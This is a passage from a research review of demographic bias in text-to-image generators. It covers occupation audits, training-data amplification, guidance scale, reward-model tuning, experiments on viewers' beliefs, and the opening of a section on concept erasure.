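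For *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, Snyder informally tallied images from people who had asked ChatGPT to picture them at work based on their past chats. Black women, nearly all in their thirties, appeared in 43% of the images, but only about 5% of the senders belonged to that group. Men and White people were common in the rest. These numbers do not measure the generator's default, because the senders were volunteers and each picture depended on a private chat history.

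### Why audits disagree

Estimates of the share of women in generated images differ most for DALL·E 3. Leppälampi and colleagues found women in 39 of 311 images, or 13%, while Cordero and colleagues found 52%, Klassert and colleagues about half, and Raza and colleagues 64%. A faulty classifier can't explain the gap, because people labelled the images in three of the four audits, including those with the lowest and highest figures. The choice of jobs doesn't explain it either. Even in occupations where over 90% of Finnish workers are women, Leppälampi and colleagues found women in only 47% of images.

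The most likely explanation, which no one has tested directly, is that the audits used different products with the same name. Leppälampi and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT in March and April 2024, whereas Cordero and colleagues used the API. A company can also change how it rewrites prompts without renaming the model. The results for race also support this explanation. Annotators working with Raza and colleagues judged that about 84% of the people in DALL·E 3's images looked Asian, compared with 22% in the audit by Cordero and colleagues.

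For Stable Diffusion, the classifier and the image settings are more suspect. Gupta and Brown report that about 40% of SDXL's nurses and at least three-quarters of its teachers were men. When Raza and colleagues had people label images from SDXL Turbo, a faster version of the same model, all ten nurses and all ten teachers were women. If three-quarters of the teachers were really men, a set of ten women would occur about once in a million tries. Gupta and Brown generated their images at 512 by 512 pixels, a quarter of the pixel count for which SDXL was designed, and set DeepFace to give a label even when it found no face. One of them checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but so small a sample, spread over 80 combinations of model and job, could easily miss frequent errors on nurses and teachers. Their finding that men predominate even in historically female jobs needs to be retested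 with human labels. The results for programmers and firefighters, where nearly every image showed a man, are much more reliable.

Prompt wording explains other differences. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Midjourney showed men in 82% of images when the prompt named the occupation and in 66% when it described the work. Klassert and colleagues also found less skew when they replaced "an accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" or asked for a group. In German, the usual word for an accountant, "Buchhalter", is grammatically masculine and can mean a male accountant. When prompts used such words, more than 80% of the faces from SD 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 were male.

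Gupta and Brown's claim that newer models are more sensitive to wording is less secure. They measured how much the share of men varied across five wordings, and this spread rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. With only 20 images per job for each wording, chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points for a job split evenly between men and women, and 5 points for a job with 95% men. SD 3 Medium has more jobs near an even split, so its spread would rise even if its sensitivity to wording had not changed.

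Different baselines also explain why two studies appear to disagree. Gupta and Brown found that women's share of the generated images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, while Klassert and colleagues found that models did not generally exaggerate gender imbalances relative to German employment statistics. The studies covered different countries, jobs and models, and Klassert and colleagues could only roughly match their occupations to German sectors. Their racial categories differed too. Klassert and colleagues classified every face as White, Black, Asian or Indian, including those of Latino and Middle Eastern people. Gupta and Brown counted these two groups separately, which may partly explain why they report a lower White share for SD 3 Medium (62% against 68%).

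### Objects

Naming a demographic group in a prompt can change the image even when it contains no people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee et al., first posted August 2025) compared prompts such as "car, one product only, no people" with versions that added "for women", "for elderly" or "for Black people". It covered nine groups and eight kinds of object, including laptops, sofas and teddy bears. The current version has 8,000 images from GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and SDXL. A vision-language model labelled each object's colour, shape and style, and its labels matched a human check 92% of the time.

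The models typically generated black sedans as cars "for men" and pink compacts or hatchbacks as cars "for women". The Jensen-Shannon divergence between men and women for car body type was 1, the maximum, which means that no body type appeared in both groups. Laptops for women were rose gold, and teddy bears for Black people were chocolate brown. In 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and demographic group, all 20 images had the same value for an attribute such as color.

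The words "for women" in a prompt specify a product aimed at women, so some difference is to be expected. Choi and colleagues accept that real tastes may differ but object that the images exaggerate the difference. They have no figures on what people buy, so the evidence for exaggeration is the uniformity of the images, since women do not all want the same car even if their average taste differs from men's.

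Choi and colleagues also compared objects generated from prompts that named no group with objects generated for specific groups. The unspecified objects were most similar to those for middle-aged people (an average divergence of 0.22) and White people (0.23), and least similar to those for elderly people and women (both 0.30). The researchers conclude that the supposedly neutral designs implicitly favour middle-aged and White people. However, "middle-aged" suggests little about how a toaster should look, so adding it may change the picture less than adding "elderly" does, regardless of the model's default. Adding instructions to avoid stereotypes reduced the differences between groups but made the objects within each group more alike.

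## Do image generators amplify the bias in their training data or repeat it?

Training pushes a diffusion model to reproduce the pictures it learns from. If a quarter of the engineers in those pictures are women, about a quarter of the engineers it generates should be women. But several studies have reported bias amplification, where the output is more skewed than the training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) concluded that most of the apparent amplification came from comparing the output with the wrong training pictures.

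### Matching training pictures to prompts

Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were both trained on the English part of LAION-5B, a then-public collection of captioned web pictures. For each of 62 occupations, they randomly drew 500 training pictures whose captions contained the job title, and generated 500 images from each of four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A portrait photo of an engineer". They used CLIP to label the gender of the people in both sets, and kept only pictures that showed a single face and that CLIP labelled with at least 90% confidence.

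They measured amplification for each job and prompt as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training pictures. A positive value means that the output is further from an even split than the training data. For example, 10% women in the output and 25% in the training data give A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The researchers left out jobs whose majority gender changed between the training data and the output. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew by 12.57 points.

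Much of this gap came from the way people write captions. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, which the test prompts never did. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. At those rates, if women were 20% of all the mechanics in the training pictures, they would be only 10% of the mechanics whose captions leave gender out. A neutral prompt most resembles those captions, so the model learns to link the word "mechanic" on its own with men more strongly than the full set of pictures warrants.

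An earlier version of the paper, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), gives the figures for engineers. In the training pictures, women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated gender, 10% of those whose captions did not, and 25% overall. Women were also 10% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's pictures. The model therefore amplified the skew by 15 points compared with all the training pictures of engineers, but not compared with those whose captions left gender out.

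The same word can also mean different things in captions and prompts. In LAION captions, "president" often refers to the head of a company or a club, but the model generates heads of state, often American ones, for the prompt "A photo of the face of a president". The researchers therefore also selected the 500 captions closest to each prompt in wording and meaning. Each correction reduced the measured amplification.

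| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions that do not state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The remaining amplification varied by prompt. In version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". It was statistically significant for two of the four prompts.

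In a final test, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average makes the model look better than it is, because most captions state a gender and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically significant. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so the model had probably not just memorised the originals.

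All these figures are averages, so jobs that are less skewed in the output than in the training data can cancel out jobs that are more skewed. The figures also don't account for the text encoder, which OpenAI trained on data it has not published.

### Why neutral prompts still matter

The corrections help to explain the skew, but they don't change what users see. Someone who types "an engineer" gets 10% women, whether the right comparison is with 25% or 10%. People do write short, neutral prompts, and a model that repeats the skew of one part of its training data still produces skewed images. The share of women also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Women made up 9% of the attorneys for "A portrait photo of an attorney", 43% for "A photo of the face of an attorney" and 65% for "A photo of an attorney at work".

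This explanation suggests a different remedy. Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, though they did not test this. If developers deleted the gender words from every engineer caption, women would make up 25% of the pictures captioned simply "engineer", instead of 10%. But the model would then have fewer examples of what "a female engineer" means.

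Girrbach and colleagues later labelled the people in LAION-400M and found that, assuming a linear relationship, how often concepts and genders occur together in the data accounts for 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This means the concepts with the most skewed training pictures also tend to have the most skewed output. It doesn't rule out amplification, because the relationship could be linear even if the output were consistently more skewed than the data.

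The developers of FLUX and the leading commercial generators have not published their training data, so outside researchers can't repeat these comparisons on these models. They can still test the later stages where a skew might grow.

### The text encoder

The embedding of a neutral prompt may already link a job with a gender. In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the associations in prompt embeddings with those in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts such as "career" and "male".

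For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 images from a neutral prompt, 100 from a masculine version and 100 from a feminine version. They used CLIP to calculate how similar any two images were. The association score for a neutral image is

association = average similarity to the masculine images − average similarity to the feminine images

A positive score means the image looks more like the masculine set. Nobody has to assign a gender to the neutral images, so the method also works for concepts other than gender. In eight tests of paired concepts, images of careers were more strongly associated with men than images of family were, with a medium effect size of 0.64. The difference between science and arts was small (0.19) and not statistically significant. Some results did not follow familiar prejudices. For example, dark skin was more strongly associated with pleasant words than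 light skin was.

To look for amplification, the researchers calculated the same score from the text embeddings of the prompts. For most occupations, the score was further from zero in the images than in the text. For "computer programmer", the score was −0.0039 in the text and 0.0186 in the images. For "chef", the text leaned towards women but the images leaned towards men.

This is weak evidence that the skew grows between the encoder and the image. Text similarities and image similarities are on different scales, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a stronger stereotype. The programmer and chef scores also changed direction, which is not amplification in the usual sense. The researchers used a guidance scale of 7.5 throughout, so some of the difference may come from guidance. Swapping one text encoder for another and keeping everything else the same could isolate the encoder's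 contribution, but this study did not do that. The claim that the encoder adds to the skew is therefore plausible but still largely conjecture.

### Guidance

The evidence for guidance is experimental, and the mathematics suggests why it can increase a skew. Most software reports the guidance scale as g = 1 + w, where w is the number in the formula given earlier, so g = 1 means no guidance. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, give a formula for the distribution that guidance aims to produce. In this notation it is

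q_g(x | y) ∝ q(x)^(1−g) · q(x | y)^g

where q(x | y) is the probability of image x with prompt y, and q(x) is its probability without a prompt. Raising g favours images that the prompt makes more likely.

Suppose a model can draw only two pictures, one of a man and one of a woman. It draws the man 70% of the time when prompted with "an engineer" and half the time without a prompt. The first factor is then the same for both pictures, so the odds of getting the man are (70/30)^g.

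| Guidance scale g | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A 70/30 split becomes almost 100/0, although the trained model has not changed. Real images differ in many ways besides gender, and real samplers only approximate the formula, so the shifts are smaller in practice.

The result also depends on the images the model generates without a prompt. If those are 70% men too, guidance leaves the 70/30 split unchanged. If they are 60% women and the prompted images would be evenly split without guidance, guidance at g = 3 produces 69% men.

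In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated images of 33 occupations at five guidance scales to measure how guidance affects bias in newer models. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across scales from 1 to 5. In a smaller test of race in Stable Diffusion 3, the average variation was 20.2 points.

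Raising the guidance scale favored the majority gender more often for mostly male jobs than for mostly female ones. For each of 25 occupations, the researchers checked whether a higher scale increased the share of the gender that holds most jobs in that occupation in the United States. In FLUX.2, it did so for 96% of the prompts about mostly male jobs but only 40% of those about mostly female jobs. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%.

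The images that FLUX.2 generates without a prompt seem to explain this. Prompts that produced about 63% women at low guidance stayed at that level when guidance increased, while prompts that produced fewer women shifted towards men. The formula predicts this pattern if images without a prompt are also about 63% women. To test this, the researchers shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male". The balance point moved to 50%, and the difference in amplification between the two sides fell from 8.2 to 4.7 points. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the suspected cause reduced the effect.

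Guidance accounts for less of the skew in FLUX.2 than the trained model does. At the most skewed guidance scale, the average occupation was 44.3 points from an even split. The share of women varied by only 15.9 points across the scales tested, so the average occupation must have been at least 28 points from an even split at every scale.

Kim and colleagues use output at low guidance as their baseline, so their results show that guidance increases the skew, but not that the output is more skewed than the training data. Roos and colleagues make the comparison with training data by testing small models trained on data with a known skew.

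These findings seem hard to reconcile with the amplification of only 2.05 points that Seshadri and colleagues found when they used gender-free training captions as prompts. One possible explanation is that a detailed caption often implies a gender through clothing or activities, so guidance has less to exaggerate than it does with a bare job title. Neither study tests this.

### Other settings and the network itself

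Like guidance, the choice of sampler can affect skew. Some samplers add fresh random noise while they remove the old noise. In experiments on a set of coloured digits, Roos and colleagues found that more steps produced more skew only when the sampler added fresh noise, and that only noise added in the middle of the process made a difference. They hypothesise that fresh noise can push an unfinished picture from an unusual outcome towards a typical one, and that the opposite happens less often because most paths lead to typical pictures.

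The researchers also argue that using a very large number of steps best reveals what a model has learned, because it brings the calculation closest to the exact equations. On that view, a model that looks balanced after a few steps may look that way because of numerical errors.

The design of the network may also contribute. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that when models were trained on unequal proportions of images of the digits 6 and 9, a small model nearly matched those proportions, while models with more layers exaggerated them. Giving the small model more parameters without more depth had little effect, so the paper attributes the amplification to the more abstract features that deep networks learn. These models took no prompts, so captions and prompt guidance cannot explain the result. The experiments also covered photographs of celebrities, but the models were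 far smaller than a commercial generator.

Something similar may happen during training. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training can first produce a model that has learned mainly the majority's traits, and that learning the minority's traits takes more training. The paper's analysis and experiments concern classifiers, so applying the result to image generators is conjecture.

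### Aesthetic selection and preference tuning

Developers also choose which pictures a model learns from and which outputs to reward. For example, they filter out sexual pictures from the web and select for visual appeal. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) notes that an automatic scorer called LAION-Aesthetics selected training pictures for Stable Diffusion. If such a scorer scores pictures of some groups higher, the selection changes who appears in the training data.

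Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more training than version 1.4 on pictures chosen for their aesthetic score, but its gender amplification was slightly lower under all four ways of selecting captions. This rough comparison suggests that the extra training did not make the gender skew much worse. It does not cover race, and the two versions share too much training to rule out an effect of aesthetic selection in general.

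After the main training, developers can tune a generator with a reward model, a network that predicts which images people will prefer. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether several reward models favour particular groups. They first searched for starting noise that made a generator produce a person of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt, such as "A photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward score, without changing the prompt or the generator.

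Optimisation often changed the apparent race or gender of the person shown. Of the images that initially showed someone who did not look White, 89% showed a White-looking person after optimisation with a reward model called HPS, and 76% did with another called ImageReward. People who looked White at first nearly always still did afterwards. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men.

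Since the researchers had chosen unusual starting noise, almost any change might have brought back the generator's default person. But when they reversed the procedure and lowered the score, people of other races mostly kept their perceived race, which suggests that the reward models favoured White faces. The race labels may also be wrong for images optimised for HPS, because CLIP assigned the labels and HPS is a modified version of CLIP.

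In a separate test without optimisation, the researchers used reward models to score sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to give men higher scores in mostly male jobs and women higher scores in mostly female ones. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* attributes such preferences to image fidelity rather than demographics. It audited LAION-Aesthetics and three reward models, including HPS and ImageReward, by making pixel-level changes to images.

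A biased reward model may have a different effect when developers use it to change a generator's weights. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined this step in video generators in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, comparing two models with versions that other developers had tuned on human preferences. The prompts described 42 everyday activities, such as baking and fishing.

| Model before and after tuning | Men before | Men after | White before | White after |
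|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope, tuned into InstructVideo | 74% | 76% | 97% | 98% |
| VideoCrafter-2, tuned into T2V-Turbo-V1 | 88% | 92% | 89% | 89% |

The shares in the table follow from the paper's bias scores. The gender figures come from prompts that named an ethnicity, and the race figures come from prompts that said only "a person". The share of men rose in both pairs, but the rise in the first pair, about two points, is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

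The paper reports that tuning reduced the dominance of White people in the second pair. Its measure subtracts an equal share from each group's actual share, and White people's score fell from 0.69 to 0.64. However, the published scores add up correctly only if the equal share was one fifth before tuning and one quarter afterwards, when Black people no longer appeared. After adjusting for this change, White people's actual share hardly moved.

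The comparison does not isolate human preferences as the cause, because the developers of T2V-Turbo-V1 also used two models trained on video. Cai and colleagues therefore tuned a video generator themselves with different reward models and found direct evidence that tuning can change who appears. The gender balance shifted depending on whether the reward model favoured men or women.

It also means tuning won't necessarily favour men. In one of the datasets used to train reward models, people preferred images of men for 18 of 26 activities. In another, they preferred images of women for 11 of 18, which is close to chance. The effect on image generators is less certain than on video, because Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only the starting noise, not the generators' weights.

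### Generated images in later training data

Generated images are now common on the web, and developers also deliberately train models on them, so a skew in one model could carry over to the next. Sakurai and Sato warn that this recycling could amplify bias with each round, but they did not test this.

Whether the skew grows depends on how many real photographs remain in the training data and whether each model amplifies the skew in that data. Suppose 70% of the people in real photographs of a profession are men, and each new model shows five percentage points more men than its training data.

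| Generated images in each training set | Men in the training data, long run | Men in the output, long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% |
| 20% | 71% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% |

The skew soon levels off when the training data is mostly real photographs, but grows much larger when it is mostly generated images. If the models only repeated their training data, the share of men would stay at 70% in every row, apart from random variation.

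In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues (*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, 2024) replaced increasing shares of the photographs in two datasets with images from Stable Diffusion, then trained new models on the mixed data. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. The new models captioned images or matched them with text, so the experiment did not test what happens when one image generator learns from another over several rounds.

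## Who is harmed by skewed images, and how strong is the evidence?

Skewed images can cause three kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when pictures leave a group out, demean it or sexualise it. Allocative harm occurs when someone loses a job, a loan or a service as a result, and quality-of-service harm when the tool works worse for some users than for others. Researchers have documented representational and quality-of-service harm by examining generated images, but have mostly inferred allocative harm from experiments on what viewers believe.

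### Representational harm

*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025) examined 400 images of hospital executives from each of three models. DALL-E's executives were 86.5% men and 94.5% White, while about half of Imagen's were men and about half were White. The study measured how often each group appeared, but not whether being left out discourages anyone from applying for such jobs. *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures* (2026) did collect viewers' opinions, but it covered only 30 images, and 13 of the 15 people in its discussion groups were women.

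Some images demean the people they depict. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used SDXL to generate 10,000 images for each of eight words, such as "intelligent" and "criminal". Most of the people in the images for "criminal" and "poor" looked Black. Those in the images for "terrorist" most often looked Middle Eastern, and none looked White.

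Skewed images might be wrong even if they change nobody's mind, just as an insult can be wrong even if nobody believes it. If so, counting the images is enough to establish the harm. But if the harm lies only in what viewers come to believe or do, experiments also need to show that the images have those effects.

Generated images can also sexualise women, and women of colour in particular. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of people of 27 nationalities. Using an automatic detector of sexual content, they found that the model sexualised women of colour more than other women. Such detectors can be biased too. Doh and Karagianni (2024), in *My Kind of Woman*, cite evidence that Microsoft's detector flagged images of women as adult content more often than images of men. That bias could inflate a gap between women and men, but it would explain a gap between women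 of different nationalities only if the detector also responded to something like skin colour or dress.

Models can also make women look attractive when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Some prompts asked for an "attractive" or "unattractive" person, while others stated only race and gender. They used embeddings to test whether each group's faces were closer, on average, to the "attractive" or the "unattractive" ones. When the prompt didn't mention looks, version 2.1's faces tended towards "unattractive" for both genders. Version 3.5's women were closer to "attractive" and its men closer to "unattractive", at least with CLIP embeddings. The newer model therefore seems to apply a beauty standard to women by default.

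### Quality-of-service harm

An image generator serves its users unequally when it draws some groups less well than others. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki generated 1,000 SDXL images for each of six races and measured how similar the faces within each race were. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had brown skin, a beard and traditional clothing. A user who wants pictures of six different Middle Eastern colleagues for a brochure therefore has to work harder than one who wants six White colleagues. Training the model further on a varied set of photographs reduced the average similarity of Middle Eastern faces from 0.61 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match.

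Other software can also perform unequally on generated faces. Doh and colleagues ran three gender classifiers on their images and found that the classifiers misclassified women more often than men, especially women generated with negative words such as "untrustworthy". Services that use these classifiers will work worse for women if the same errors occur with real faces, but a test on generated faces can't show whether they do. The researchers also counted an error whenever a classifier's label didn't match the gender in the prompt, so some errors may have occurred because the generator drew a face that didn't look like a woman's.

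### Experiments with generated images

Allocative harm requires a longer chain. Someone has to see the images, change their beliefs about a group, and then treat a real person differently. Experiments have tested whether generated images change people's beliefs.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people images of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and showed another 50 people fractals (abstract geometric patterns). White men appeared in 85% of the financial manager images, although men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States.

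Each participant saw 100 screens of three images, each shown for 1.5 seconds, or two and a half minutes in total. Before and after this, the participant looked at 100 sets of six photographs and chose the person in each set they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Each set showed a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, matched for age and attractiveness.

| Person chosen | Before generated images | After generated images | Before fractals | After fractals |
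|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

White men's share of the choices rose by 5.8 percentage points among people who saw the generated images and fell by 1.1 points among those who saw fractals. A drop in Asian women's share accounted for more than half of the rise. The difference between the two groups, about 7 points, is statistically significant. Its Cohen's d is 0.46, which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect. The estimate is imprecise because the study had so few participants (95% confidence interval 1 to 13 points). The researchers replicated the result in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task.

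The participants knew they were looking at AI-generated images of financial managers and answered the same question before and after seeing them, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The comparison with fractals also can't show whether the skew caused the change, since a balanced set of images of financial managers might have shifted people's choices too.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki avoided this second problem by comparing skewed images with more varied ones. In four preregistered experiments, people in the United States looked at six images and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of accountants who are men. Some saw six men generated by SDXL, while others saw three men and three women generated by the researchers' modified version. For each question, 135 other people gave an estimate without seeing any images.

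| Question | Effect of skewed images on estimates | Effect of varied images on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| How many people in a given job are White? | No significant change | Lower |
| How many people in a given job are men? | Higher | Lower |
| How many Middle Eastern men have beards? | Higher | Lower |
| How many Middle Eastern women cover their heads? | Higher | Lower |

The researchers interpret lower estimates as less bias, but a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Some of their skewed sets were also more extreme than SDXL's usual output. By their count, 61% of the chefs SDXL draws are White, so six White chefs in a row would appear only about once in 20 tries.

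Telling participants that an artist had made the images, instead of an AI, made no significant difference. This suggests that labelling images as AI-generated would not protect viewers from their influence. Labels did matter when Glickman and Sharot asked people to judge whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad. When an AI adviser disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI, but 17% if they thought it was a person. People may treat advice differently from an illustration, which they can absorb without deciding whether to trust it.

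### Evidence from image searches and language models

Two studies by Guilbeault and colleagues, among the most widely cited evidence, examine pictures that people find online, and the second also examines language models. Neither involves generated images, so they apply to image generators only by analogy.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, recruited a nationally representative US sample for a Google search experiment, which 423 people completed. Participants in one group each searched for images of 22 occupations, and those in another searched for written descriptions of occupations in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

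Whether they leaned toward men or women, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the other groups. If we read the ratings as shares, this is like raising an estimate from 70% men to 73%. The effect was statistically significant but small, especially given that the images people chose were much more gendered than the texts (by 0.42 on the same scale).

Participants also took an Implicit Association Test on gender, science and liberal arts. The image group showed stronger implicit bias than the control group but did not differ significantly from the text group. Three days later, only the image group still showed more bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results "suggestive", partly because psychologists disagree about how reliable such tests are.

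The second study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no clear age difference between working women and men. This makes it harder to attribute the younger women in generated images to the makeup of the workforce, but the census data do not give ages for men and women within each occupation.

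In an experiment with 459 people, one group searched Google for an image of each occupation and then estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who picked an image of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who picked an image of a man. This difference probably overstates the effect of the images, because compared with a control group, people who picked a woman guessed 1.75 years lower and people who picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher, a gap of 2.4 years.

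Participants also chose their own images, so someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have looked for a picture to match. In the control group, people who associated a job with women guessed a worker age 2.15 years lower than people who associated it with men did. The image searches widened this gap by 0.84 years, and that increase is the better estimate of their effect.

The evidence that searching for images amplifies bias in hiring preferences is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It is mainly a correlation across 54 occupations, in which jobs associated with men had higher ideal hiring ages. The people who gave those ages were in the control group and had not searched for images of the jobs. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022) offers more direct evidence, because it reports that male-dominated image results influenced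 participants' choices in hypothetical hiring scenarios.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan also had ChatGPT write and score tens of thousands of CVs. It made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names, and gave them almost a year less experience. It scored older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, by about 0.04 points per year on a 100-point scale, or just over one point across 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men. A one-point difference could matter if an employer interviewed only the highest scorers, but no real applicants took part. In an article by Walsh for the University of California, Delecourt suggested that misrepresentations online "could be widening gaps in the labor market". This is an inference, because the study did not measure jobs or pay.

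Advice written by a language model can also change how people judge individuals. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers in photographs. Stereotyped suggestions that seemed to come from an AI increased participants' gender stereotyping. Suggestions that went against the stereotype reversed this effect, though they were less persuasive. But these were direct recommendations about a person, which are a stronger intervention than a picture beside an article.

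### How large is the harm?

The experiments show that skewed images can change people's beliefs for at least a few minutes. However, viewing images for two and a half minutes changed only about six choices in every hundred, and the effect may fade. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that nobody knows how long it lasts. The only delayed measurement in these studies, a test of implicit bias three days after image searches, is not strong enough to settle the question.

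Everyday exposure could have a larger or smaller effect than the experiments suggest. People may see generated images for years, but they rarely see 300 pictures of financial managers in a row, and they also meet real financial managers. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, report that people were generating more than 34 million images a day in December 2023. A small effect on many people can add up to a large one, but only if it lasts or new images keep renewing it.

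Another objection is that the pictures people used before were skewed too. Image generators add harm only to the extent that their images are more harmful than those they replace, which often come from stock-photo websites. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, found that White models appeared on 86% of the covers of *Vogue Japan*. They also used GPT-4 Vision to label poses on film posters in 11 languages, and nearly everyone in a pose it classed as sensual was a woman.

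Even so, generators may be more skewed than the images they replace. Guilbeault and colleagues found that men made up an average of about 57% of the people shown in Google Images across 685 occupations, compared with 54% in the US workforce. Every version of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested produced at least 70% men, though for a different and much shorter list of jobs.

White actors' share of roles in American films fell from a peak of 85% in 1996 to 56% in 2023, while the White share of Stable Diffusion's images rose slightly over its four versions. A generator that keeps reproducing older pictures could slow this kind of change. Skew in images made by people can also be harmful. In experiments with 1,800 people, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues also found evidence that more diverse magazine covers and film posters can reduce bias.

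Users can also ask for more varied images. Baum and Villasenor generated 20 images of "a successful person" with DALL·E 3, and all of them appeared to show young White men. Adding "diverse and representative" to prompts produced more varied people. This helps users who notice the problem, but people who later see the images in an advertisement or a news story did not write the prompt. Naming a group in the prompt can also replace one stereotype with another, as when SDXL generated Middle Eastern men who looked nearly identical.

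Finally, an unequal mix may be what users want. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (2026) reports a preregistered survey of a representative US sample. Participants estimated the actual share of women in a social category and gave the share they considered appropriate in generated images. They generally preferred realistic proportions to idealised ones. By that standard, images of construction workers can show fewer women than men without causing harm, as long as they show some women. But people's ideas of what is realistic depend partly on the pictures they have seen. If skewed images raise their estimates of how many accountants are men, they may come to accept the skew as accurate.

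## How is a concept erased from an image generator?

Researchers developed concept erasure mainly to stop image generators from producing nudity and imitating living artists. They have also used it on objects, cartoon characters and celebrity likenesses. Earlier safeguards had not worked well. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked sexual images, but users could switch it off because the code was public. The developers then removed explicit pictures from the training data for version 2.0, and training it took 150,000 hours of GPU time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested version 1.4, without its filter, and version 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce offensive images. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

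Concept erasure tries to stop a model from drawing something, such as nudity, whichever training images taught it to do so. Machine unlearning instead tries to remove the influence of particular training data. If a photographer asks a company to delete 200 portraits from its training set, machine unlearning tries to produce the model the company would have had without them. That model could still draw portraits, because it learned from millions of others. Concept erasure doesn't require anyone to find the images that taught the concept, which is useful because, as Gandikota and colleagues point out, a model may have learned the concept from a large and unknown part of its data.

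Erasure methods assume that a model represents different concepts at least partly separately, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) explain in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. If two concepts share much of their representation, removing one will damage the other.

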